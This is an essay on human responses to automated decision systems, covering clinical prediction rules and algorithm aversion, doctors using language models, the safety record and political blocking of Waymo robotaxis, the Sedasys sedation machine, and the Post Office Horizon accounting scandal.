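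Half the studies could fairly be called draws. Grove and Meehl favor the rule in these cases because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

The evidence that statistical rules outperform doctors is much weaker for diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that tested rules against doctors on the same patients, with 46 comparisons between them. The rule and the doctors missed about the same proportion of cases in 36 comparisons. The rule missed fewer in two and more in eight. No rule missed fewer cases than the doctors while also ruling out the disease in more patients.

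Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences arise because the rules and the doctors use different thresholds for suspecting disease. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, the rule caught 96% of the clots and the doctors caught 71%. But the rule cleared only 24% of the patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. A hospital that followed the rule would miss fewer clots but send far more healthy people for scans. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. In most of the 46 comparisons, the doctors also recorded their findings in a structured way before giving an opinion, which may have made them more systematic than usual.

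The evidence that statistical methods outperform clinicians is strong for forecasts such as who will relapse, reoffend or drop out, but much less clear for diagnosis.

### Programs that passed their trials

Two early computer programs did well at diagnosis and treatment. In the early 1970s Timothy de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, and his colleagues built one for sudden abdominal pain. It stored how often each symptom occurred with each of several conditions, such as appendicitis, and combined these frequencies using Bayes' theorem. In a trial of 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was correct about 92% of the time, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor's. In a later trial of more than 16,000 patients in eight hospitals, the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from about 46% to 65%. Some of that gain probably came from the forms the doctors had to fill in and the feedback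 they received, neither of which required a computer.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules written with the help of specialists, and it could list the rules behind any recommendation. In a test published in 1979, eight outside experts judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had chosen each treatment. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists from Stanford's faculty.

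De Dombal's program was used in some places outside Leeds but never became a normal part of emergency medicine, and MYCIN never entered routine use, though neither failed for lack of accuracy. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to sit at a terminal, which few wards had, and type in facts already in the patient's notes. It was also unclear who would be legally responsible if a doctor followed bad advice from the program.

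### Why doctors left the rules alone

Inconvenience can't be the whole reason doctors ignored statistical rules, because they also ignored rules that needed only a pencil. *Barriers to apply cardiovascular prediction rules in primary care* (Eichler, Zoller and colleagues, 2007) surveyed general physicians in two Swiss cantons about formulas that estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. Guidelines recommended the formulas, but 74% of the 356 physicians who replied used them rarely or never.

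Of these 263 doctors, 58% said that a single number could not capture a patient's complex situation, 54% worried about overtreatment, and 51% said they knew their patients well enough to judge the risk without a formula. Far fewer complained about lack of time or not knowing the rules. The answers are not entirely consistent, since 46% said they relied on single risk factors such as cholesterol, a cruder method than the formula most of them considered too simple. Only about half the physicians returned the questionnaire, and Eichler and colleagues suspect that those who did were keener than average, so the true share of doctors who don't use the rules may be higher.

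Some of this distrust was reasonable. Cowley and colleagues cite a review of 101 rules for treating children, which found that researchers had tested only 8% in a wide range of new settings and none to see whether using them improved care. One rule for finding serious bacterial infections in feverish children was useless when tested on new patients. A doctor may have been right to ignore an untested formula or Epic's sepsis alerts. But the distrust was not very discriminating, because the Swiss doctors rejected well-known rules for the same general reasons.

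Fear of being sued is harder to assess. Cowley and colleagues list it among the known barriers to using rules, but they also cite evidence that doctors find rules useful for legal protection. Both can be true, because a rule that protects doctors who follow it also exposes those who overrule it to legal risk. A doctor who expects to often disagree with a rule may therefore prefer not to consult it.

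Professional pride also mattered. Some doctors believe that rules threaten their autonomy, or that patients will think less of doctors who use them. Grove and Meehl also cite fear of losing work and dislike of computers that compete with human minds, but they mostly blame poor scientific training. They were partisans in this dispute and wrote about their opponents with some contempt. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, think irrationality doesn't fully explain the resistance. They give the example of evidence-based medicine, which Gordon Guyatt and others promoted in the early 1990s. Guyatt first called it "scientific medicine", which offended colleagues because it implied that their work had been unscientific. The movement still met resistance after it was renamed, but nearly every medical school now teaches it. When a machine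 would take over paid work, as automated sedation would have done for anaesthetists, professionals can actively oppose it rather than just ignore it.

Emergency doctors did adopt the Ottawa ankle rule for deciding which ankle injuries need an X-ray. Before the rule, they ordered X-rays for many patients who they thought almost certainly had no fracture. In one survey, 70% of emergency clinicians in Canada and Britain said they used the rule frequently. It saved time and supported a decision that many of them already wanted to make. Swiss doctors, by contrast, had to do extra work to use the heart-disease formulas, and the result might show that their own estimates were wrong.

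### Rejecting and following advice in experiments

Experiments can test whether people still reject a better method when lawsuits, workflow and professional pride play no part. Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues reported such experiments in an influential 2015 paper. Participants made forecasts for money, such as how well business students would do on their course. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model was. All then chose whether to rely on the model or on a human forecaster, who was sometimes the participant themselves.

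People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it. According to Swofford and Champod, this was true even of people who had seen it beat the human, and in one task the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. People seem to forgive a person for a mistake that would make them give up on an algorithm. This makes oversight harder, because the obvious way to help people judge a machine is to show them its results, and any accurate record will include errors.

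In 2019, Jennifer Logg and her colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. Lay people generally moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because Logg's participants mostly had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's had. Doctors resemble the groups that resisted in both papers, because they are experts and they remember patients for whom the rule was wrong.

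A more recent experiment seems to show aversion on a very large scale, but its numbers need careful interpretation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

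In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the advice against the picture, the results were as follows:

| Share of rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the percentages appear to be shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice (1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets), and the advice would have been correct in only about half of those rounds. If so, the cadets failed to switch in 229 of roughly 258 rounds with correct advice. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of those 229 rounds they were probably right already and had no reason to switch. The 44% and 45% are therefore weak evidence of how often people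 reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The figures for wrong advice are easier to interpret, because switching to a wrong answer is clearly a mistake. The public followed wrong advice in an estimated 18.2% of the rounds where it was given, and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but the surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. Encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

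### When overriding pays

A clinician who follows a statistical rule except when she thinks it is wrong is acting reasonably, but she can end up less accurate than the rule alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and she uses her own judgement instead for 200 of them. She chooses these cases quite well, because the rule would have been right about only 130 of them (65%), compared with 670 of the other 800 (84%). But they are difficult cases for her too, and she is right about only 110 (55%). The total is now 670 + 110 = 780, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

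She correctly noticed where the rule was less accurate than usual, but she was even less accurate on those patients. For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the rule improves the results only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with it. In the example, she and the rule might agree on 100 of the 200 patients. Of the other 100, the rule would be right for 60 and she would be right for 40, which accounts for the 20 extra errors. The rule could therefore be less reliable than usual for these patients and still be the better guide.

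Clinicians' best reply is that they see facts a statistical rule lacks. Meehl accepted this. In his famous example, a formula may predict very reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Broken legs are too rare for a sensible researcher to include in the formula.

The reply works when the missing fact is obvious and nearly decisive. For example, a doctor should overrule a heart-risk formula that does not include a severe inherited disorder she knows the patient has. The reply is much weaker when the doctor is relying on a general impression of the patient. In most of Grove's studies the clinicians had extra facts, and these rarely gave them an advantage. Sarbin's counsellors also had extra information, because they had met every student. Almost every patient has something unusual about them,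 so a clinician who treats each oddity as a broken leg will override the formula far too often. Cowley and colleagues report that when doctors overruled or did not consult a rule for suspected heart attacks and similar emergencies, their decisions were less efficient than the rule's would have been.

If a particular kind of fact often justifies an override, researchers can usually add it to the formula, as Wittman did with the psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and Meehl also point out that a clinic could find out whether its own staff's overrides help by having somebody count the hits and misses. This would take a few hundred cases and very little mathematics. Without such a count, a clinician can judge her overrides only from memory.

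People may also be better at judging when to override a machine if they know where it tends to fail. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 lay people to guess whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Those who also saw how confident the AI was in each prediction, or how accurate it had been for similar people, were better at telling when to trust it. This information was far from a perfect guide, because the experimenters chose cases so that the AI was highly confident in half of its mistakes. Clinicians using an ordinary statistical rule seldom get this much information about when it might be wrong.

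### Doctors with language models

Several of the old objections don't apply to language models. A doctor can describe a patient in ordinary words, broken leg included, and the model gives reasons for its answer. But doctors don't always benefit from using one. In a trial that Ethan Goh and his colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. Many of the doctors with access evidently got little from it. This is consistent with a meta-analysis of human–AI teams, which found that on average the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

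Results from 2025 were more favorable to combining doctors with AI. Goh's group gave 92 doctors written cases about what to do next, such as whether to start a treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 has since been far surpassed. In a larger study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians whose record system included an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The assistant ran in the background and showed an alert only when it detected a possible problem, so clinicians didn't have to remember to consult it. There was no clear difference in whether patients said they felt better. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, helped run the study.

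Doctors can also follow a machine's advice too readily. In another trial in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI, and all were free to disregard the advice. For half of them, the experimenters had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%. The trial was small, but it suggests that the long neglect of formulas does not reliably predict how doctors will treat a machine that explains its advice in fluent sentences.

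## Robotaxis: a capable machine blocked in some places and spreading in others

Doctors could ignore a formula because it did nothing until they consulted it. A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It does the whole job, so the drivers it would replace have no advice to ignore and can only try to keep it off the road. In the United States, they have so far succeeded in New York and Massachusetts, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has spread to 15 markets elsewhere.

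### How much safer the cars are

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes by their automated cars, while about half of all human crashes go unreported, so IIHS dropped every incident that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower.

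Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was slightly higher than theirs. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's rivals, because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, also found significantly fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since claimed on its website that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average drivers would have had, a difference of 35 crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 38 for average drivers. That is a large difference even allowing for luck, provided the estimate for human drivers is sound.

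Critics reply that the average driver is the wrong comparison. Averages include drunk drivers and teenagers, whereas a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional. In July 2026 the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in New York, compared Waymo's national record with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of the worst ones. An opinion article in City Journal gives the figures:

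| | Waymo, nationwide | New York for-hire vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 2.15 |
| Crashes with a death or serious injury | 3 in 220 million miles | 16 in 1.75 billion miles |
| The same, per million miles | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.003 to 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

Waymo's three crashes in the second row are far too few to show that its rate of the worst crashes is higher than that of New York's for-hire fleet, though the row made headlines because the rate it gives for Waymo is one and a half times the fleet's. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the fleet's, its cars would have about two such crashes in 220 million miles on average, and they would have three or more about a third of the time by chance alone.

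One of the three crashes barely involved Waymo. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a human driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. The crash killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. Counting crashes regardless of blame is reasonable over thousands of crashes, when bad luck evens out, but three crashes are too few for that.

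The for-hire figure is doubtful too, because 15 of the 16 crashes were fatal. Among all New York vehicles, crashes with a death or serious injury outnumbered fatal ones by about 13 to 1. Taxi crashes are presumably not that much deadlier, so the for-hire figure probably uses a much narrower definition of serious injury. City Journal adjusts for this by assuming that taxis have the same mix of serious and fatal crashes as other vehicles, and estimates that Waymo is about eight times safer. This is only a guess, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the definition.

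The researchers have since retracted their safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The problem they describe concerns the serious crashes, but they withdrew the whole comparison, so the 0.71 and 2.15 figures also need some caution.

Better definitions would not settle the matter quickly, because even if analysts knew the for-hire rate exactly, they would need roughly 4 billion Waymo miles for a good chance of detecting a true difference of 50%. Waymo reports 270 million miles through June 2026. City Journal complains that New York demands proof that requires billions of miles of driving while refusing to let Waymo drive them. Waymo could drive them elsewhere, but it has warned against applying its record in one place to another.

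Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers in most of the places studied, and probably fewer than New York's professional drivers. No one knows whether they also kill or seriously injure fewer people than those professionals do.

### Failures that crash rates miss

A robotaxi can fail without adding to the crash statistics. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked the streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. The following spring, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway.

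School buses have been a more persistent problem. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymos near its buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the company said it had updated every car, and that in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The regulator is separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

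In another incident that January, a Waymo correctly stopped behind a school bus, but then drove on because a remote human assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were there.

These failures differ from ordinary bad driving because thousands of cars run the same software. If the software mishandles school buses, the fleet will repeat the mistake in every city until the company corrects it. A correction that works can also reach every car at once. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* that companies want permission to break the rules dangerously now because their cars may save lives someday.

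Robotaxis also add traffic. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, which draws on Waymo's operations in California, a robotaxi drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for an Uber or Lyft in New York. The later *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California from July to September had no rider, which works out at 1.92 miles per passenger mile. The journalist David Zipper points out that cars can be safer per mile and still cause more crashes if people drive much more. But if robotaxis have a third as many injury crashes per mile, total mileage would have to triple to cancel the benefit. Zipper's objection is stronger if robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken the subway, which is much safer than any car.

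### Where opponents won and where they lost

New York State requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars with a safety driver and no passengers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in the rest of the state. Taxi and rideshare drivers objected that job losses upstate would soon affect the city too. Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports that she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The city test permit expired in March with no replacement. By June, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) had attributed the company's defeat to the taxi lobby, the unions and the mayor.

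Spending on lobbying did not overcome this opposition. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports what the two companies spent lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. Most of the money came from an Uber-backed group that wanted an insurance overhaul, so the total overstates the push for robotaxis.

In California the unions have had much less success. The Teamsters, a large union that represents many drivers, called for the state to suspend Waymo's service. Instead, the state's Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion to 18 counties in August 2026. Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission, recorded 29 responses supporting Waymo's original request and no protests against a supplement about unaccompanied children and service disruptions. That month the Teamsters' California branch was suing the state over new rules for self-driving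 trucks, which it said could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026).

California did restrict Waymo three months later, for a different reason. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including those where no regulator had asked it to. This is close to the oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for. The officials had the power to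 act on a specific failure, and they did not need to drive better than the machine to notice it. They left the service on city streets alone.

The Minneapolis City Council tried to restrict robotaxis before they had started service there. On 1 October 2026 it voted 7 to 6 to require a licensed person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. That person would have to have access to the steering and brakes and earn at least the minimum wage. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* quotes a supporter who said the rule was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers' jobs. Waymo called it a de facto ban.

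The ordinance would probably have done more for jobs than for safety. IIHS notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous enough to wear down a driver's attention, and a monitor who watches a good robotaxi all day would have even less to do. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance as a "backdoor ban". An override needed nine votes, and the attempt failed on 15 October, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The day before, neighbouring St. Paul had ordered a study of driverless vehicles, which FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* describes as a first step before any rules.

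Massachusetts decided against allowing robotaxis almost out of public view. Agency Checklists (2026) reports that in February 2026 the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, called adopting driverless cars a "moral imperative" and asked whether anyone would withhold an inoculation that kept 80% of people out of the emergency room because they were worried about the staff's jobs. In April and May he met labour leaders to discuss a plan to allow robotaxis, and they rejected it. The governor, Maura Healey, was up for re-election, and MASSterList's *Healey scores union points* describes strained relations with the unions that had helped to elect her. Her economic development bill did not mention robotaxis, and neither chamber of the legislature added them.

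The Boston Globe reported the retreat only on 30 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The decision also hurt some people. At a hearing in Cambridge in October, a city official who works on disability access said the cars were a key to independence for many people who cannot drive (Boston 25 News, *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge*, 2026). Such passengers are harder to organise than drivers, and the people who would avoid a crash because a machine was driving don't know who they are.

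Outside these places the cars are spreading fast. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It operates in several cities in Texas and Florida. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). California accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month, only 8% above the previous peak in April. The fleet is still small, with fewer than 4,000 cars nationwide, while New York City has nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles. Blocking has kept Waymo out of some valuable markets, but it has not stopped the technology from improving elsewhere.

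### Sedasys had permission but few buyers

Organised workers are not responsible for every failure of a machine that might replace them. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations, is often cited as one they defeated. It delivered the drug propofol, monitored the patient's breathing and oxygen, and regularly prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded slowly or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the dose.

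In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated by Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen than those who received the trial's usual care, which was older sedatives given by the examining doctor's own team. The trial did not show that Sedasys was better than an anaesthetist using propofol, so the evidence that it outperformed the people whose jobs it threatened was weaker than the evidence for Waymo. Its main attraction was its price of about $150 per procedure, when an anaesthetist could add as much as $2,000 to the bill.

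The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the machine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013. The approval limited it to light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

Weak sales were therefore the direct cause, and the anaesthetists contributed at most indirectly, in that they may have influenced the FDA's conditions, which reduced the savings by requiring an anaesthetist close at hand. But the FDA had its own reason for caution, because too much propofol can stop a patient breathing. Several commercial problems also had little to do with the anaesthetists' campaign. Many doctors preferred deeper sedation than Sedasys could give, and some practices earned money by billing insurers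 for anaesthesia, so a cheaper method would have cut their income. Nobody can separate these influences precisely, but hospitals could have bought the machine if they had wanted it badly. In New York, by contrast, robotaxis have willing customers but no permission.

### What it takes to block a machine

Drivers had three advantages in the places where they won: they were an organised group with votes, Waymo could not operate without permission, and everyone could see what the machine was and whose job it did. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* describes a hearing where a Boston city councillor said "Waymo is a robot" and objected to the company calling its software a driver.

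But California's drivers are organised too, and robotaxis are just as visible there. The existing rules mattered a great deal, because they would stay in force if politicians did nothing. New York and Massachusetts already banned driverless taxis, so opponents there only had to prevent a change. California already had a working permit system and regulators who looked mainly at safety. In Minneapolis, opponents had to pass a new rule, and their one-vote majority was too small to override a veto.

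Opponents of most AI software lack at least two of the drivers' advantages. An insurance company that wants a language model to assess claims usually needs no licence specifically for the model, so officials have no obvious opportunity to refuse it. The software is also harder to notice than an empty driver's seat, and a policyholder may never learn whether a person or a program turned down her claim. There are exceptions, such as medical software that needs approval before doctors can use it.

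Workers threatened by software have votes, but many have no union. An employer can also let software take over gradually by hiring fewer beginners, and people it never hired cannot strike. Well-organised workers can restrict AI even where it needs no licence that officials could refuse. Hollywood's writers, for example, won limits on studios' use of AI through a strike in 2023.

Local bans can protect taxi drivers better than they can protect most office workers. A robotaxi in Phoenix cannot pick up a passenger in Manhattan, so New York can ban robotaxis without losing its taxi trade to Arizona. If New York banned translation software, publishers could send the work to a state or country that allowed it. The more work people can do over the internet, the more places would have to join a ban for it to protect jobs.

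Developers can still withhold a powerful model, as some did in 2026. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles robotaxis. They are large, visible buildings that need land, electricity and usually a local permit. Residents can block one in their town, but the company can often build it elsewhere and keep serving customers in that town.

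## The Post Office Horizon system: a computer believed over the people it accused

The people who ran Britain's post offices had no choice about using Horizon, an accounting system that the state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon's figures showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated them as fact and held the people running the branch responsible, prosecuting hundreds of them. In many cases the figures were wrong and no money was missing.

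### How money that never existed could go missing

Subpostmasters run most branches under contract, often in a shop they also own. Horizon was both their till and their ledger. It was built by ICL, which later became part of the technology firm Fujitsu. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), by the High Court judge Peter Fraser, described how a branch was meant to balance. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the branch's cash and stock were supposed to match the figures in Horizon. The system then recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated what the branch should hold at the end. The subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and any difference was a surplus or a shortfall.

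Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £30,000 and pays out £25,000. It should hold £15,000, and it does. But if a fault makes Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice, the expected figure rises to £17,000. The balance sheet then shows a £2,000 shortfall, exactly as it would if someone had stolen the money. However long the subpostmaster searches, she won't find the £2,000, because the second deposit never happened.

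The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes some of Horizon's faults. Around 2000, several branches reported "phantom sales" that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw them happen, but Fujitsu still blamed the users. Years later a subpostmaster called Latif, whom the Post Office trusted to train others, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and the money disappeared from the system. Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. The bugs took effect only occasionally, so a branch could balance for years before anything went wrong.

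Subpostmasters had almost no way to prove that a bug was to blame. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, so they had to ring a helpline. Fujitsu kept a log of every keystroke, which could have shown what had happened, but its contract limited how many times a year the Post Office could request this data. The Post Office usually used less reliable summaries instead. Fujitsu also kept records of known bugs, which subpostmasters never saw, and its staff could change a branch's data remotely in a way that made the change look like the subpostmaster's own.

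She also couldn't leave a shortfall unresolved, because her branch could not begin a new trading period until she had declared its accounts complete. If she could not explain the shortfall, she could pay it herself or sign accounts she knew were false, which is a crime. Some people who had stolen nothing signed false accounts because they could not afford to pay.

### Jacqueline McDonald's case

Jacqueline McDonald took over a village post office in December 2006. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations* describes her case largely from her own evidence, on which the inquiry has not made detailed findings. In October 2008 her manager told her that, according to Horizon, the branch was holding about £50,000 in excess cash. She knew nothing about it. The Post Office sent in auditors, suspended her and asked her for more than £93,000, which she didn't have.

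In the period just before the audit, McDonald called the helpline 256 times about transactions and balancing. She says it gave her no meaningful assistance. So many calls would be odd behaviour for a thief, but would fit either a faulty system or a confused bookkeeper. Someone would have had to examine the keystroke log to find out which.

In 2009 the Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty to six counts of false accounting. Her barrister later advised her to admit the theft as well, to reduce her sentence, and she did. In January 2011 a judge sentenced her to 18 months. She spent four and a half months in prison and the same time at home under curfew with an electronic tag. She lost her business and her home, and was still bankrupt in 2022. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction on 23 April 2021.

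Sub-postmasters who denied everything could fare worse. Harjinder Butoy, who ran a branch in Nottinghamshire, refused a plea bargain because he believed he had done nothing wrong. A jury convicted him of stealing most of an alleged £206,000, and he was sentenced to 39 months in prison. By his account, auditors had visited a week before they found the shortfall and told him everything was fine. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions on the same day as McDonald's.

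### Counting the victims

Published figures for the number of victims range from a few dozen to more than 14,000, mainly because they cover different groups:

| Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| 39 | People whose convictions the Court of Appeal quashed in April 2021 |
| About 555 | Claimants in the group lawsuit that led to the 2019 judgment |
| 736 | People the Post Office prosecuted from 2000 to 2014 (an estimate) |
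| About 1,000 | People in the whole United Kingdom convicted on Horizon evidence, whoever prosecuted them |
| Over 14,000 | People who had received compensation by 30 September 2026 |

The figure of 736 comes from Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), and the estimate of 1,000 from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. The lower figure counts prosecutions and leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland, where public prosecutors brought the cases. The inquiry's figure counts convictions, and the inquiry estimates that another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, went to court but were not convicted. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department, with help from the Post Office, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters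 for benefit fraud, who are hard to place in either count. These groups do not fully explain the gap, and Williams found it difficult to be precise.

Families told the Post Office that 13 people, six of them former postmasters, had taken their own lives because of Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of each death, but considers it a real possibility that Horizon contributed to all 13. Guildhall Chambers gave a figure of four suicides in 2024, before the Post Office gave the inquiry its list of deaths. At least 59 other people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

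Most people who received compensation never faced a criminal charge, but had paid for losses that did not exist or lost their branches. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts total payments at about £1,731 million by the end of September 2026, with 87% of the claims received so far settled. The average is roughly £120,000 per person, but it is not very informative because some claimants had lost a few hundred pounds and others had gone to prison.

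### How the Post Office defeated objections

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) concludes that subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office installed Horizon. The complaints grew louder over the years, and Members of Parliament took them up. The Post Office used several methods to prevent the complaints from changing anything.

The first was the contract, which made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. But the Post Office told them they had to make good every loss, whatever the reason. Fraser called this "oppressive behaviour". If a subpostmaster rang the helpline to challenge a shortfall, the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt, and at most gave her a year to pay. She would owe the money even if she resigned. Many people therefore paid,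 and the books then showed a debt that the subpostmaster had apparently accepted.

Many subpostmasters also say that helpline staff gave them the impression that nobody else had the problem. Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, was one of them, according to his family. His sister tried to tell him about the others, but by then he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013, after he and his parents had put most of their savings into repaying the Post Office.

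This isolation also meant that each subpostmaster saw only her own report, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could see them all. One unexplained shortfall shows very little about a computer system, since the person reporting it may have miscounted or may be lying. A few hundred similar reports from people who don't know each other are much harder to explain that way.

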